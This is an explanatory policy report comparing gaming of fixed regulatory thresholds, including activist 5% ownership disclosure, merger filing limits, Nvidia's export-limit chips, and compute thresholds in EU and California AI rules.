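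One explanation is that small funds compete for clients' money. Clients want skilled managers, and a skilled manager can tell which campaigns are likely to succeed. By supporting a winning campaign, a fund gains a reputation for skill that it wouldn't get by staying out, and this attracts new money. Since a campaign wins only if enough shareholders take part, each fund is more willing to join when it expects others to.

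In the model, a campaign succeeds if the participants' combined stake is at least as large as the managers' resistance, which is also measured as a percentage of the shares. Suppose skilled small funds own S% of the company, joining costs each of them c, and a reputation for skill is worth R. Each has a good idea of how hard the managers will resist but doesn't know how its own estimate compares with the others'. A fund that is exactly undecided therefore thinks that any fraction of the skilled funds, from none to all, is equally likely to join. If the resistance is T%, it puts the chance of success at 1 − T/S. It is undecided when the expected reward equals the cost:

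R × (1 − T/S) = c, so T = S × (1 − c/R)

T is the strongest resistance that the small funds can overcome. A lead activist with an L% stake raises T to L + S × (1 − c/R). The lead's stake counts in full because the lead knows how strong the resistance is and takes part whenever the campaign can succeed.

If skilled small funds own 9% of a company and joining costs two-thirds of what the reputation is worth, they can overcome resistance of only 3%. Adding a lead investor with 6% raises that figure to 9%. If skilled small funds held that 6% instead, the same combined 15% could overcome resistance of only 5%. A lead investor can therefore bring a pack into action just by taking a stake, without recruiting anyone.

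The model also predicts a burst of trading, as owners who can't gain a reputation from the campaign sell to funds that might. Brav and colleagues found this in the ten days after Schedule 13D filings. At the largest third of target companies, abnormal trading equaled more than 30% of the activist's typical stake, or roughly 2% of the company. Thomas Kirchner of Quaker Funds, which buys small stakes just after activists file, told the researchers that lead activists know followers like his fund will support them, but that the process is "formally uncoordinated".

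This is good evidence about followers who buy in after the filing is public, but weaker evidence about the period Wong studied. In the model, everyone can see every trade, whereas in practice a lead investor builds its stake in secret. Brav and colleagues cite research showing heavy trading between the threshold crossing and the filing, which they say could reflect leaks.

### Followers who read the lead's trades

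*Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism* (Cisternas, 2026), a 7 May post on the Harvard Law School Forum, describes a newer model that allows for secrecy, in which a lead fund can influence other funds through its trades alone. This is difficult because if the lead buys heavily, the market expects it to improve the company, and the price rises before followers can profit. But if it buys little, followers doubt that it will put in much effort.

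The lead can get around this because a follower knows how much it is willing to do, and the market doesn't. If large leads tend to be paired with large followers, signs of heavy buying push the price up to reflect both investors' efforts. The lead therefore holds back, which leaves the shares cheap enough for the follower to buy a bigger stake and take on more of the campaign's cost. If large leads tend to be paired with small followers, the price rises less, so the lead can buy aggressively and show the follower that it is serious.

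Both investors can benefit from taking turns. The lead bears only part of the campaign's cost, and the follower avoids bidding against the lead for the same shares. Cisternas concludes that a tacit arrangement can replace an explicit one. The investors don't have to communicate, so regulators would have little evidence to use under a rule that requires proof of an understanding. AI developers could likewise coordinate by responding to one another's published results, without any agreement that would let a rule count their work together.

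The theory predicts that activism adds less value where investors' positions are more alike, according to Liberty Street Economics (2023), the New York Fed's research blog. The blog finds this consistent with smaller price gains at large companies, where investors' positions have more scope to be alike. This is weak support, because large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. The full article by Cetemen, Cisternas and colleagues (2026) makes a more distinctive prediction, that a lead investor who is trying to influence others trades in a partly predictable pattern. In the standard theory, the market cannot predict an informed trader's orders.

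### How to tell the explanations apart

Messages and call records would be the best evidence of tipping, but researchers rarely have them. Dated trades for each fund would also help. Followers who infer the lead's buying from market data should buy after its orders have moved prices or volume, and should buy less when those orders have had no noticeable effect. Followers who buy before there is a noticeable effect were probably tipped.

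Campaigns that a lead investor abandoned before filing would be even more useful evidence. If the lead's usual partners had also bought shares in those targets, and similar funds with no connection to the lead had not, private contact would be the likelier explanation. This test isn't possible with Wong's sample, which includes only campaigns that led to a filing. On present evidence, packs probably form through both tips and imitation, with tips mattering more before the filing and imitation more afterwards.

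### What the SEC decided about tips

In 2022 the SEC proposed to remove the word "agree" from its group rule and to state that tipping someone off about a coming Schedule 13D would form a group. Commenters objected that shareholders would be afraid to talk to one another. The SEC dropped the proposal in October 2023 and issued guidance instead, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

Under the guidance, investors may form a group if one tells others about its upcoming filing to get them to buy, and they buy as a direct result. In the worked example, the lead and its three followers could be a group holding 15% if the lead had called to say that a filing was due next week, hoping they would buy. If the followers had only noticed the trading volume, they would not be a group, because similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one. The guidance might also not have covered TCI's conversations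 in early 2007, when TCI held less than 5% and was months away from filing.

According to the SEC's text, which the law firm Nixon Peabody reproduces, an exchange of views does not by itself make investors a group if they don't intend to act together in acquiring, holding or selling shares. They can discuss a company's long-term performance or plan a joint approach to its managers, provided they aren't seeking control.

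The commenters had a reasonable fear. If similar behaviour were enough to make investors a group, two pension funds with 3% each might stop discussing a badly run company. Delaware's courts have already used a wider idea, "conscious parallelism", when judging poison pills. In 2014 one upheld a pill at the auction house Sotheby's, partly because three hedge funds that had bought its shares might have been working together. But *Unpacking Wolf Packs* points out that one of the three sold its stake soon after the company adopted the pill, and another mainly wanted Sotheby's to return cash to shareholders. Adding up their shares would have overstated what any of them could do.

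The comment proposes that activists who together pass 5% should have to name the investors they told about a planned proxy fight, with penalties for leaving anyone out. This would reveal much of a recruited pack without requiring anyone to prove an agreement. It would not reveal followers who worked out the plan on their own, and an activist could hide its real allies by naming dozens of people it had barely spoken to.

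## How much do investors buy before disclosure falls due?

An investor can build a sizeable stake in secret without swaps or allies, because Section 13(d) gives it several days to file after crossing 5% and lets it keep buying in the meantime. Most activists add only a little during this period. In a study of about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds, the median fund owned 6.3% of its target when it filed. But a few investors have bought much more, and some have gained time by filing late.

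An investor can hold its stake just under 5% until it is ready to buy quickly. It can also cross 5% and buy as much as possible before the disclosure deadline. Or it can report as a passive investor on Schedule 13G, later decide to influence the company, and delay disclosing the change.

In the earlier example, news of the stake lifts the share price from $20 to $22. A fund that goes from 5% to 6.3% before filing buys 1.3 million shares at the lower price and saves $2.6 million.

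Disclosure rules are hardest to police when an investor changes its plans after filing. An investor that has filed Schedule 13G must switch to Schedule 13D once it wants to influence control of the company. Hunton's *SEC Enforcement Action*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that the investor may not vote its shares or buy more between changing its purpose and filing Schedule 13D. But outsiders can't see when the investor changes its mind, so they can't easily tell when the deadline started to run.

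### What activist funds disclosed

In *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (2013), Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues studied Schedule 13D filings that activist hedge funds made between 1994 and 2007, when investors had ten calendar days to file after crossing 5%. About 45% of the filings came eight to ten days after the crossing, and nearly a fifth came on the tenth day. A quarter of the funds reported stakes of 5.4% or less, while a tenth reported at least 14.6%.

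About 10% of the funds' filings, 193 in all, were late. This understates the number of late filings, because the researchers counted business days and the law set the deadline in calendar days. More than 20% of the filings came after the tenth calendar day, though some of those were on time because the deadline had fallen on a weekend.

Funds that took longer to file did not end up with larger stakes. The median stake was 7.4% for funds that filed within a day of crossing the threshold and 6.2% for those that took eight to ten days. The extra days may still have helped some funds buy more. A fund that buys one large block may jump from 4% to 8% in an afternoon, finish buying, and file the next morning, while a fund that buys in small lots needs more time. Testing whether a longer deadline leads to larger stakes would require comparing what the same fund buys under a long deadline and a short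 one, which isn't possible with these data.

Trading volume on the day a fund crossed 5% was about 400% higher than normal. Bebchuk and colleagues inferred that funds did most of their buying beyond 5% on that day and the next, and that cutting the deadline by 60% would therefore reduce those purchases by much less than 60%. Wong found that most of the crossing-day trading came from other investors, so total volume is a rough guide to what the fund bought.

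### The petition for a one-day deadline

Bebchuk and colleagues were responding to Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a law firm that advises companies on takeover defence. In March 2011 the firm petitioned the SEC to cut the disclosure deadline from ten days to one. It argued that computerised trading let investors buy huge numbers of shares in seconds, and it described a few cases where activists had built large stakes before filing.

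The researchers concluded that the firm had overstated the problem. The firm's cases were not typical, and the median stake had stayed roughly level for 14 years, so new technology did not appear to have made the old deadline obsolete. They also warned that a shorter deadline would have costs for shareholders. Target companies' shares beat the market by about 6% on average in the 20 days either side of the crossing date. If a shorter deadline reduced what activists expected to earn, they would take on fewer companies. Managers who learned of a stake sooner could also adopt a poison pill sooner. Of 805 companies with pills, 76% had set the trigger at 15% or lower.

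Partners at the law firm had rejected the call for data before the study appeared. They wrote that nobody could seriously dispute how much easier rapid buying had become since 1968, and they did not want reform to wait for an "endless and ultimately inconclusive academic debate". The figures begin in 1994, so they can't show whether stakes grew in the 25 years before that, but easier buying doesn't prove that investors bought more. The level trend also doesn't show that ten days was acceptable in 2007, since it may always have been too long. Bebchuk and colleagues accepted that longstanding policy concerns might justify a change.

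### What investors' own trades show

Investors who file a Schedule 13D must list their trades from the previous 60 days, and these lists show their buying much more clearly than total trading volume does. The SEC staff memo *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023) used the lists from 2,371 filings made from 2011 to 2021, mostly by investors who had bought on the open market.

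About two-thirds of the investors had finished buying by the fifth calendar day after they crossed 5%. Only 8% bought a tenth or more of their stake after that day, and only 2%, or about four campaigns a year, bought a quarter or more. This supports Bebchuk and colleagues' inference that most buying happens early. However, the staff left out late filers, who may include the investors who gained most from delay.

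The investors who kept buying after the fifth day also tended to have more to gain. Their targets' shares beat the market by 9.6% around the filing date, compared with 4.7% where the investor had already finished buying. Prominent activists ran 37.5% of the campaigns in which buying continued and about a quarter of the others. Bebchuk and colleagues similarly found that funds took longer to file when the share price rose more around the filing. The median stake of 6.3% is therefore a poor guide to what the deadline is worth to the investors who use it most.

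Late filing is more common among investors who are probably not activists. The staff counted 11% of the open-market filings as late, but 34% of filings that mostly followed events such as mergers, share awards to executives and private sales. These investors often acquire their whole stake in one or two transactions, so filing late seldom helps them buy shares more cheaply.

### From ten calendar days to five business days

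The SEC adopted the shorter deadline in October 2023, and it took effect on 5 February 2024. It also applies to investors who lose the right to use Schedule 13G. The change cuts the time available for buying by less than half, because five business days usually span a full week. An investor that crossed 5% on a Monday used to have eight more trading days, until Thursday of the following week, and now has five, until the following Monday. An investor that crosses on a Friday loses only one trading day.

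The staff's memo tested the SEC's original proposal of five calendar days, which is shorter than the final deadline, so the final rule interferes with less buying than the memo's figures suggest. According to the SEC, about 29% of investors who filed an initial Schedule 13D in 2022 filed early enough to meet the new deadline, while 34% filed on the last day the old rule allowed.

AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, summarised the disagreement within the SEC. SEC chair Gary Gensler wanted to reduce the information gap between investors seeking control and everyone else. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the change would deny a fair reward to an investor who had worked hard to find a mismanaged company and plan its recovery.

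The staff's estimates give some support to both. The staff estimated that a five-calendar-day deadline might prevent losses of about $93 million a year for people who sold to other well-informed traders. That figure excludes people who sold to the activist. If the four campaigns a year that relied most on late buying never happened, shareholders would miss gains of about $810 million. But the staff did not predict that activists would give up. They could buy faster, accept a smaller stake, or buy more after filing.

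There is little evidence on how the new deadline has affected investors' buying. Polk, Buchheit and colleagues (2024), in *Shrinking the 13D disclosure window will benefit non-activist investors*, found that investors earned excess returns by legally delaying their filings, whatever the target's size or profitability. They expect the new deadline to reduce those returns, but they base this on filings under the old rule. A direct test would compare investors' trades before and after February 2024. If investors now do more of their buying on the day they cross 5%, the stakes they disclose may hardly have changed.

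AI rules could have the same weakness. If a developer is allowed to keep training a model, or start using it, after crossing a compute threshold but before reporting it, the length of that delay matters as much as the threshold.

### Stakes just below 5%

Neither Bebchuk and colleagues nor the SEC's staff measured how many investors stop just short of 5%, because their data come from investors who filed. Bebchuk and colleagues also searched the news and found 42 campaigns, out of 2,040, in which the fund held less than 5%. That 2% leaves out funds that stayed quiet, because they would not have been in the news. Some of the 42 may not have been trying to avoid disclosure, since 5% of a very large company costs more than many funds can spend.

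If many investors were staying below the 5% threshold to avoid disclosure, far more stakes would fall between 4.8% and 5% than between 5% and 5.2%. Researchers could look for such a cluster in the lists of holdings that investment managers with at least $100 million must file every quarter. These lists would not show that an investor had held 4.9% for a few weeks if its stake changed before the quarter ended.

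A tenth of the funds in the Bebchuk study reported stakes of 5.1% or less, just above the 5% threshold. A fund that feared publicity could easily have sold enough shares to stay below it, so some activists probably don't mind filing, or even want the attention. The incentive to stop at 4.9% is strongest for an investor that still has a lot to buy.

### HG Vora and Ryder

HG Vora, a New York investment adviser, reported in February 2022 that it was a passive owner of 5.6% of Ryder, a truck-leasing company. By mid-April it had bought another 2.05 million shares and owned 9.9%, but the public still knew only about the 5.6%. An institution using the short form had to report again soon after the end of any month in which it passed 10%, and HG Vora was about 50,000 shares short of that.

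HG Vora had been talking to private equity firms about a possible purchase of Ryder since November 2021. On 26 April 2022 it considered making its own bid and started drafting an offer letter, and the next day it asked its lawyers about a Schedule 13D. The SEC (2024) found that it had formed a control purpose by 26 April, so the schedule was due on 6 May. HG Vora filed it on 13 May, the day it offered to buy the whole company for $86 a share, well above the market price.

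Between 27 April and 12 May, HG Vora also bought cash-settled swaps on 450,000 Ryder shares. The bar on buying shares after a change of purpose generally doesn't cover such swaps. The swaps would earn HG Vora $450,000 for every dollar Ryder's share price rose, and the price rose significantly when the bid became public. HG Vora paid a $950,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The swaps alone would have earned that much from a rise of a little over $2 a share.

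HG Vora bought its extra shares before 26 April, so on the SEC's findings it was allowed to buy them but reported them late. If it had formed a control purpose during its earlier talks, it would have bought many of those shares while wrongly claiming to be passive. Hunton says the SEC seemed to consider earlier dates plausible, and finds it unclear exactly what established the purpose. An investor can profit from that uncertainty by exploring a takeover for months before anyone can prove that it has decided on one.

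### Musk and Twitter

In January 2022 Elon Musk's wealth manager told a broker to start buying Twitter shares, but not to go above 5%. According to the SEC's complaint against Musk (2025), the broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about disclosure, but neither Musk nor the wealth manager did so in February or March. On 8 March the wealth manager, on Musk's instructions, told the broker to keep buying past 5%.

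Musk crossed the disclosure threshold on 14 March and had to file by 24 March, when he owned more than 7% of Twitter. He didn't file, and by 1 April he had spent more than $500 million on further shares, which raised his stake above 9%. He disclosed it on 4 April, 11 days late, and Twitter's share price rose 27% that day.

The SEC alleged that Musk underpaid by at least $150 million for the shares he bought after the deadline. The complaint lists purchases of about 13.2 million shares, at average prices between $38.20 and $40.30. At the 4 April closing price of $49.97, those shares would have cost about $144 million more, so the SEC's figure is plausible. The figure depends on the assumption that a filing on 24 March would have moved the price just as much, even though it would have revealed a stake of about 7% rather than 9%.

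Musk also added about two percentage points to his stake between 14 and 24 March, roughly as much as he bought after the deadline. The people who sold to him in those ten days missed the same jump in price, but the deadline had not yet passed, and the SEC's claim did not cover their losses.

Musk first filed as a passive investor, on Schedule 13G. By then, according to the complaint, he had told Twitter's chief executive and board members that he was considering buying the company. He switched to Schedule 13D a day later, after accepting a seat on the board. Sidley's *US SEC Charges Musk With Late Filing, Punts on 13G Eligibility Issue* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the SEC did not explicitly allege that he had used the wrong form. Lateness was easier to prove because the SEC did not have to show what Musk intended.

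The case ended with a $1.5 million penalty, about 1% of what Musk had allegedly saved. A trust in his name was to pay it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge approves Musk's $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite 'red flags'*, reports that the penalty was the SEC's largest for a violation of Section 13(d) alone. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026 despite serious misgivings. Washenko (2026), in *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment*, quotes the judge as writing that the settlement's fairness was for citizens "to decide at the ballot box".

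## What happens when a fixed line decides whether a review takes place?

An investor who crosses the 5% ownership threshold only has to publish information. Under other thresholds, a company must wait while officials decide whether it may go ahead. In the United States, this is how the rules for large mergers and exports of powerful AI chips work, so they are closer to a safety review of an AI model. A company that stays below one of these thresholds avoids a possible refusal as well as publicity.

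### How merger notification works

Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, and can ask a court to block the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), only about 15–20% of US deals are large enough to need a filing.

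Congress created this system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, competitors could merge quietly and combine their operations before the government noticed, which made them very hard to separate. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year for growth in the economy. Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026) reports that the lowest is now $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million in 2025.

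A merger that harms competition is just as illegal below the threshold as above it. The agencies can still challenge a small merger, even after it has closed, but they first have to find out about it.

### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

In February 2001, Congress raised the merger filing threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann used this change in his main study, *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), to test whether the old filing requirement had discouraged competitors from merging.

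The agencies stopped receiving notice of nearly all the newly exempt mergers. Figures in Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) show that notifications in this size range fell from 1,732 a year before 2001 to 5 a year afterwards, and investigations fell from 160 to 12. Investigations of larger mergers, which still needed a filing, fell only from 286 to 250.

Wollmann couldn't simply count mergers before and after the change, because a merger boom ended at about the same time. Newly exempt mergers actually fell from 2,128 a year to 1,595. He therefore looked at how mergers within an industry changed relative to other mergers, since competitors have more to fear from an antitrust review. He did this for the newly exempt mergers and again for the larger ones, then subtracted the second result from the first:

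extra mergers = (same-industry change − other change, newly exempt) − (same-industry change − other change, larger)

The result was about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. The larger group included some enormous deals, so he repeated the calculation without mergers worth more than $150 million. Same-industry mergers then rose, relative to other mergers, by 293 a year in the newly exempt group and by 58 in the larger group, which reduced the estimate to 235 extra mergers a year.

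This design makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. If companies had generally become keener to buy competitors, larger mergers would have been affected too, and savings on paperwork would have encouraged all the newly exempt mergers, including those between companies in different industries. But Congress had raised the threshold above deals that competitors would previously have been reluctant to propose, so the study doesn't show companies adjusting their deals to fit under it.

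In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that nobody had shown these mergers to be harmful. Wollmann identified competitors by standard industry codes, which are often far broader than the markets in which companies compete. For example, two funeral homes in different states share a code even though they have no customers in common. Stapp also suggests that some companies may have been avoiding mistaken enforcement. Wollmann himself wrote that his findings didn't establish which threshold was best.

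The study may also have missed many mergers, because Wollmann had to leave out the deals with no published price, which make up about 60% of the main commercial database. In a later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that among these deals, too, same-industry deals rose relative to others after 2001. Deals without a published price also became more common. Companies with an exempt merger have a reason to say little about it, because an announcement could alert the agencies.

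*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that were more and less exposed to the 2001 change. It links the change to a shift towards same-industry deals and towards companies that make repeated acquisitions. A company that buys ten small competitors separately may never cross a threshold that applies to each deal.

### Deals priced just below the threshold

Deliberate avoidance should leave a cluster of deals just below the threshold, as with stakes just under 5%. Wollmann decided against looking for one at $50 million because companies tend to choose round prices. His data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only a handful priced about $100,000 higher or lower. He also noted that the law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, and he expected the penalties to deter them.

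Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the filing thresholds. Because the threshold changes every year, they could distinguish this cluster from a preference for round numbers. The cluster moved with the threshold, and there was none at the level due to apply the following year, as they explain in a 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title. They also found no cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which never need a filing.

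Companies appear to have kept the price down through the terms of their contracts. Deals just below the threshold more often included earnouts, later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs. The parties must estimate what an earnout is worth, which gives them some freedom over the deal's official value. Buyers also offered sellers benefits outside the price, such as a job for the target's chief executive or weaker rights for the buyer to claim damages later. Some of these terms may be ordinary bargaining, but a seller who accepts a lower price in return for them gives up less than the lower price implies.

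Competitors' share prices rose more after these deals when the merging companies were in the same industry. This is a reason for concern, because competitors gain if a merger lets every company in the industry charge more, while a merger that only made the combined company more efficient would normally hurt them.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see whether companies buy potential competitors in order to shut them down. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development if the buyer already had a drug or drug project that was for the same kind of disease and worked in the same way.

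Deals for small drug companies are often exempt from notification up to $200 million in 2000 terms, because the companies have few assets or sales. Overlapping deals clustered just below that threshold, while other deals didn't. Staying below it would save both kinds of buyer the same paperwork, so the difference suggests that buyers in overlapping deals feared review.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared drugs from deals within 5% of the threshold. Companies launched 1.8% of the drugs bought just below it and 9.1% of those bought just above it. They discontinued 94.6% of the first group and 83.3% of the second. The gap might exist because cheaper projects are worse, so the researchers repeated the test at an invented threshold of $150 million and found no significant difference.

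The launch figures are limited evidence of gaming because so few drugs launched. The percentages match one launch among 56 drugs below the threshold and six among 66 above it, so two or three more launches below the threshold would have removed most of the gap. The comparison also included deals without overlap. The clustering of overlapping deals is better evidence. Even if companies are gaming the threshold, the effect on patients is uncertain, because the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug companies. *Killing Innovation* concludes that current evidence doesn't show companies getting away with harming consumers.

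### AI chips built below the export limits

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). Officials would presume refusal, so chips above the rule's limits were effectively banned for most buyers.

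A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. One was a processing performance of 4,800, which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The other was for link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* lists this limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

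Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could keep the full processing performance and reduce only the link speed.

In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from its chip limits and added performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The density limits cover smaller chips that buyers could combine to get around a limit on each chip. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

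Nvidia responded with three more chips. In the table, the performance and density figures follow from the chips' reported specifications.

| Limit or chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022 limits** | 600, and | 4,800 | Not counted |
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19.4 |
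| **October 2023 limits** | Not counted | 4,800 | Any |
| | | or 2,400, with | 1.6 |
| | | or 1,600, with | 3.2 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 64 | 1,912 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 64 | 1,544 | 5.2 |

Each of the new chips fell just short of a different limit. The H20 was 1.3% below the 2,400 performance limit, the L20 was slightly below the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 was 3.5% below the 1,600 performance limit. Three near misses by one company within weeks of a new rule are unlikely to be due to chance.

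The 2023 rule also covered more countries and applied the presumption of refusal to companies with a Chinese parent even if they were based elsewhere, which made it harder to buy through a foreign subsidiary. Some companies had asked for more time to adapt to such rules, but officials replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Investors similarly keep buying shares before a filing falls due.

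Because the rules no longer counted link speed, the H20 could have the H100's full 900 GB/s. It also had faster memory than the H100, which helps a chip run a finished model because generating text requires constantly reading the model from memory. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials notified the company directly, without first publishing a new numerical limit. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

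The government then agreed to license H20 sales in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some more powerful chips. Chips qualified if their processing performance was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualified, with more than six times the H20's processing performance. Chinese buyers therefore stood to gain far more from this decision than from any chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits.

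### When does staying below the line satisfy the rule?

Designing a chip to comply with an export limit is lawful avoidance. BIS published the limits so that exporters would know what they could sell. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the 2022 link speed limit also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia couldn't comply by selling an A100 with a setting that the buyer could reverse, so the A800 had to be a slower product.

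The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance. If the rule was meant to make it harder to train advanced models in China, selling H20s in place of H100s was roughly the intended result. The A800 is harder to defend on these grounds, because it kept all of the A100's processing performance and two-thirds of its link speed.

Pricing a merger just below the filing threshold does little to reduce its harm. If the only two dialysis clinics in a town merge, patients lose their choice of clinic whether the price is slightly above the threshold or below it. A company that buys a smaller competitor because buying a larger one would require a filing may be doing what Congress wanted, but only if smaller mergers do less damage. Gaming a threshold is therefore most damaging when a company can reduce the measured quantity without reducing the danger.

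### What would show that a line had failed?

Clustering shows that companies respond to a line. To show that the line has failed, researchers would need evidence that the harm it was meant to prevent occurs below it, and that a review would probably have stopped that harm. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* provides both kinds of evidence for US dialysis clinics. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of these changes had to be reported.

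The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of reportable deals that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but it almost never did so when such a deal was exempt, even if the deal created a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who needed hospital treatment rose by 4 points from 64%. These figures answer much of Stapp's objection, at least for dialysis. Among hospitals, however, reported and unreported mergers appear to have had similar average effects on prices.

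Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. The benefit estimate depends on a model of how patients and companies would have behaved, and the cost estimate leaves out what companies would have spent on filings. A longer notification form, which a federal court in Texas struck down in February 2026, would have cost companies an estimated $139 million a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, 92% of reported deals led to no investigation, and the FTC couldn't name one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have caught.

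A company can also avoid merger review by changing the form of a deal. In a "reverse acquihire", it hires another company's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In March 2026, the agencies asked for comments on whether their rules should cover such deals. Lowering the price threshold wouldn't bring these deals under review if they don't count as acquisitions.

The best evidence that the 2022 chip limits failed comes from how buyers used chips that fell below them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time, so the limits clearly didn't prevent advanced training in China. They may still have slowed it or made it more expensive. To find out, researchers would need to compare the time and cost of training similar models on H800s and H100s, and to know how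 many chips Chinese developers would have bought without the limits.

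## Which AI rules are triggered by compute or capability, and how far do they resemble ownership rules?

The EU and California already impose duties on AI developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has chosen a secret threshold based on a model's cybersecurity capabilities. The compute thresholds resemble the 5% ownership rule fairly closely, because in both cases the threshold is a published number and the regulated party measures itself against it. A capability threshold resembles the ownership rule less, because capability can't be counted the way shares can.

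### The EU AI Act

The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI models apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

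The compute threshold is therefore a proxy for high impact capabilities, which are harder to measure and which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, proposes estimating these capabilities from scores on varied benchmarks. Principal components analysis would reduce the scores to a few overall measures. This could identify a strong model that had used little compute, though the result would depend on the choice of benchmarks.

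The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power resembles the anti-evasion clause in US ownership rules, but it is easier to use. The US clause requires showing that an investor had a plan or scheme to evade reporting, while the Commission only has to show what the model can do or how much impact it has. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore still face the full duties, whatever its motive. But the Commission first has to find out that the model exists, and it may have received no notice.

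A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the duty also applies when a developer expects to cross the threshold. The duty can therefore apply at the planning stage, because developers reserve computing power well in advance. Ownership rules differ here, since an investor doesn't have to file anything when it only plans to buy 5% of a company.

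Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30%, without becoming a provider. If the original developer did the same training, the compute would count towards its own model's total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the one-third test applies only to other companies and that the original developer's later training never creates a new model.

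If the modifying company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. In this example, a company that didn't know the original figure would therefore face a stricter rule. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold still has duties only for its modification. The European Commission expects most modifications to fall below the threshold.

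Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers may not avoid the duties by keeping a model in-house, because the Act may cover models they never release to the public (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

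Article 51 also requires the Commission to update its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, because the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP rises as training methods improve. Congress has been able to leave the 5% ownership threshold unchanged since 1970 because 5% of a company's shares always carries the same fraction of the votes.

### California and New York

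California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other significant modifications. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model on which it intends to use that much compute.

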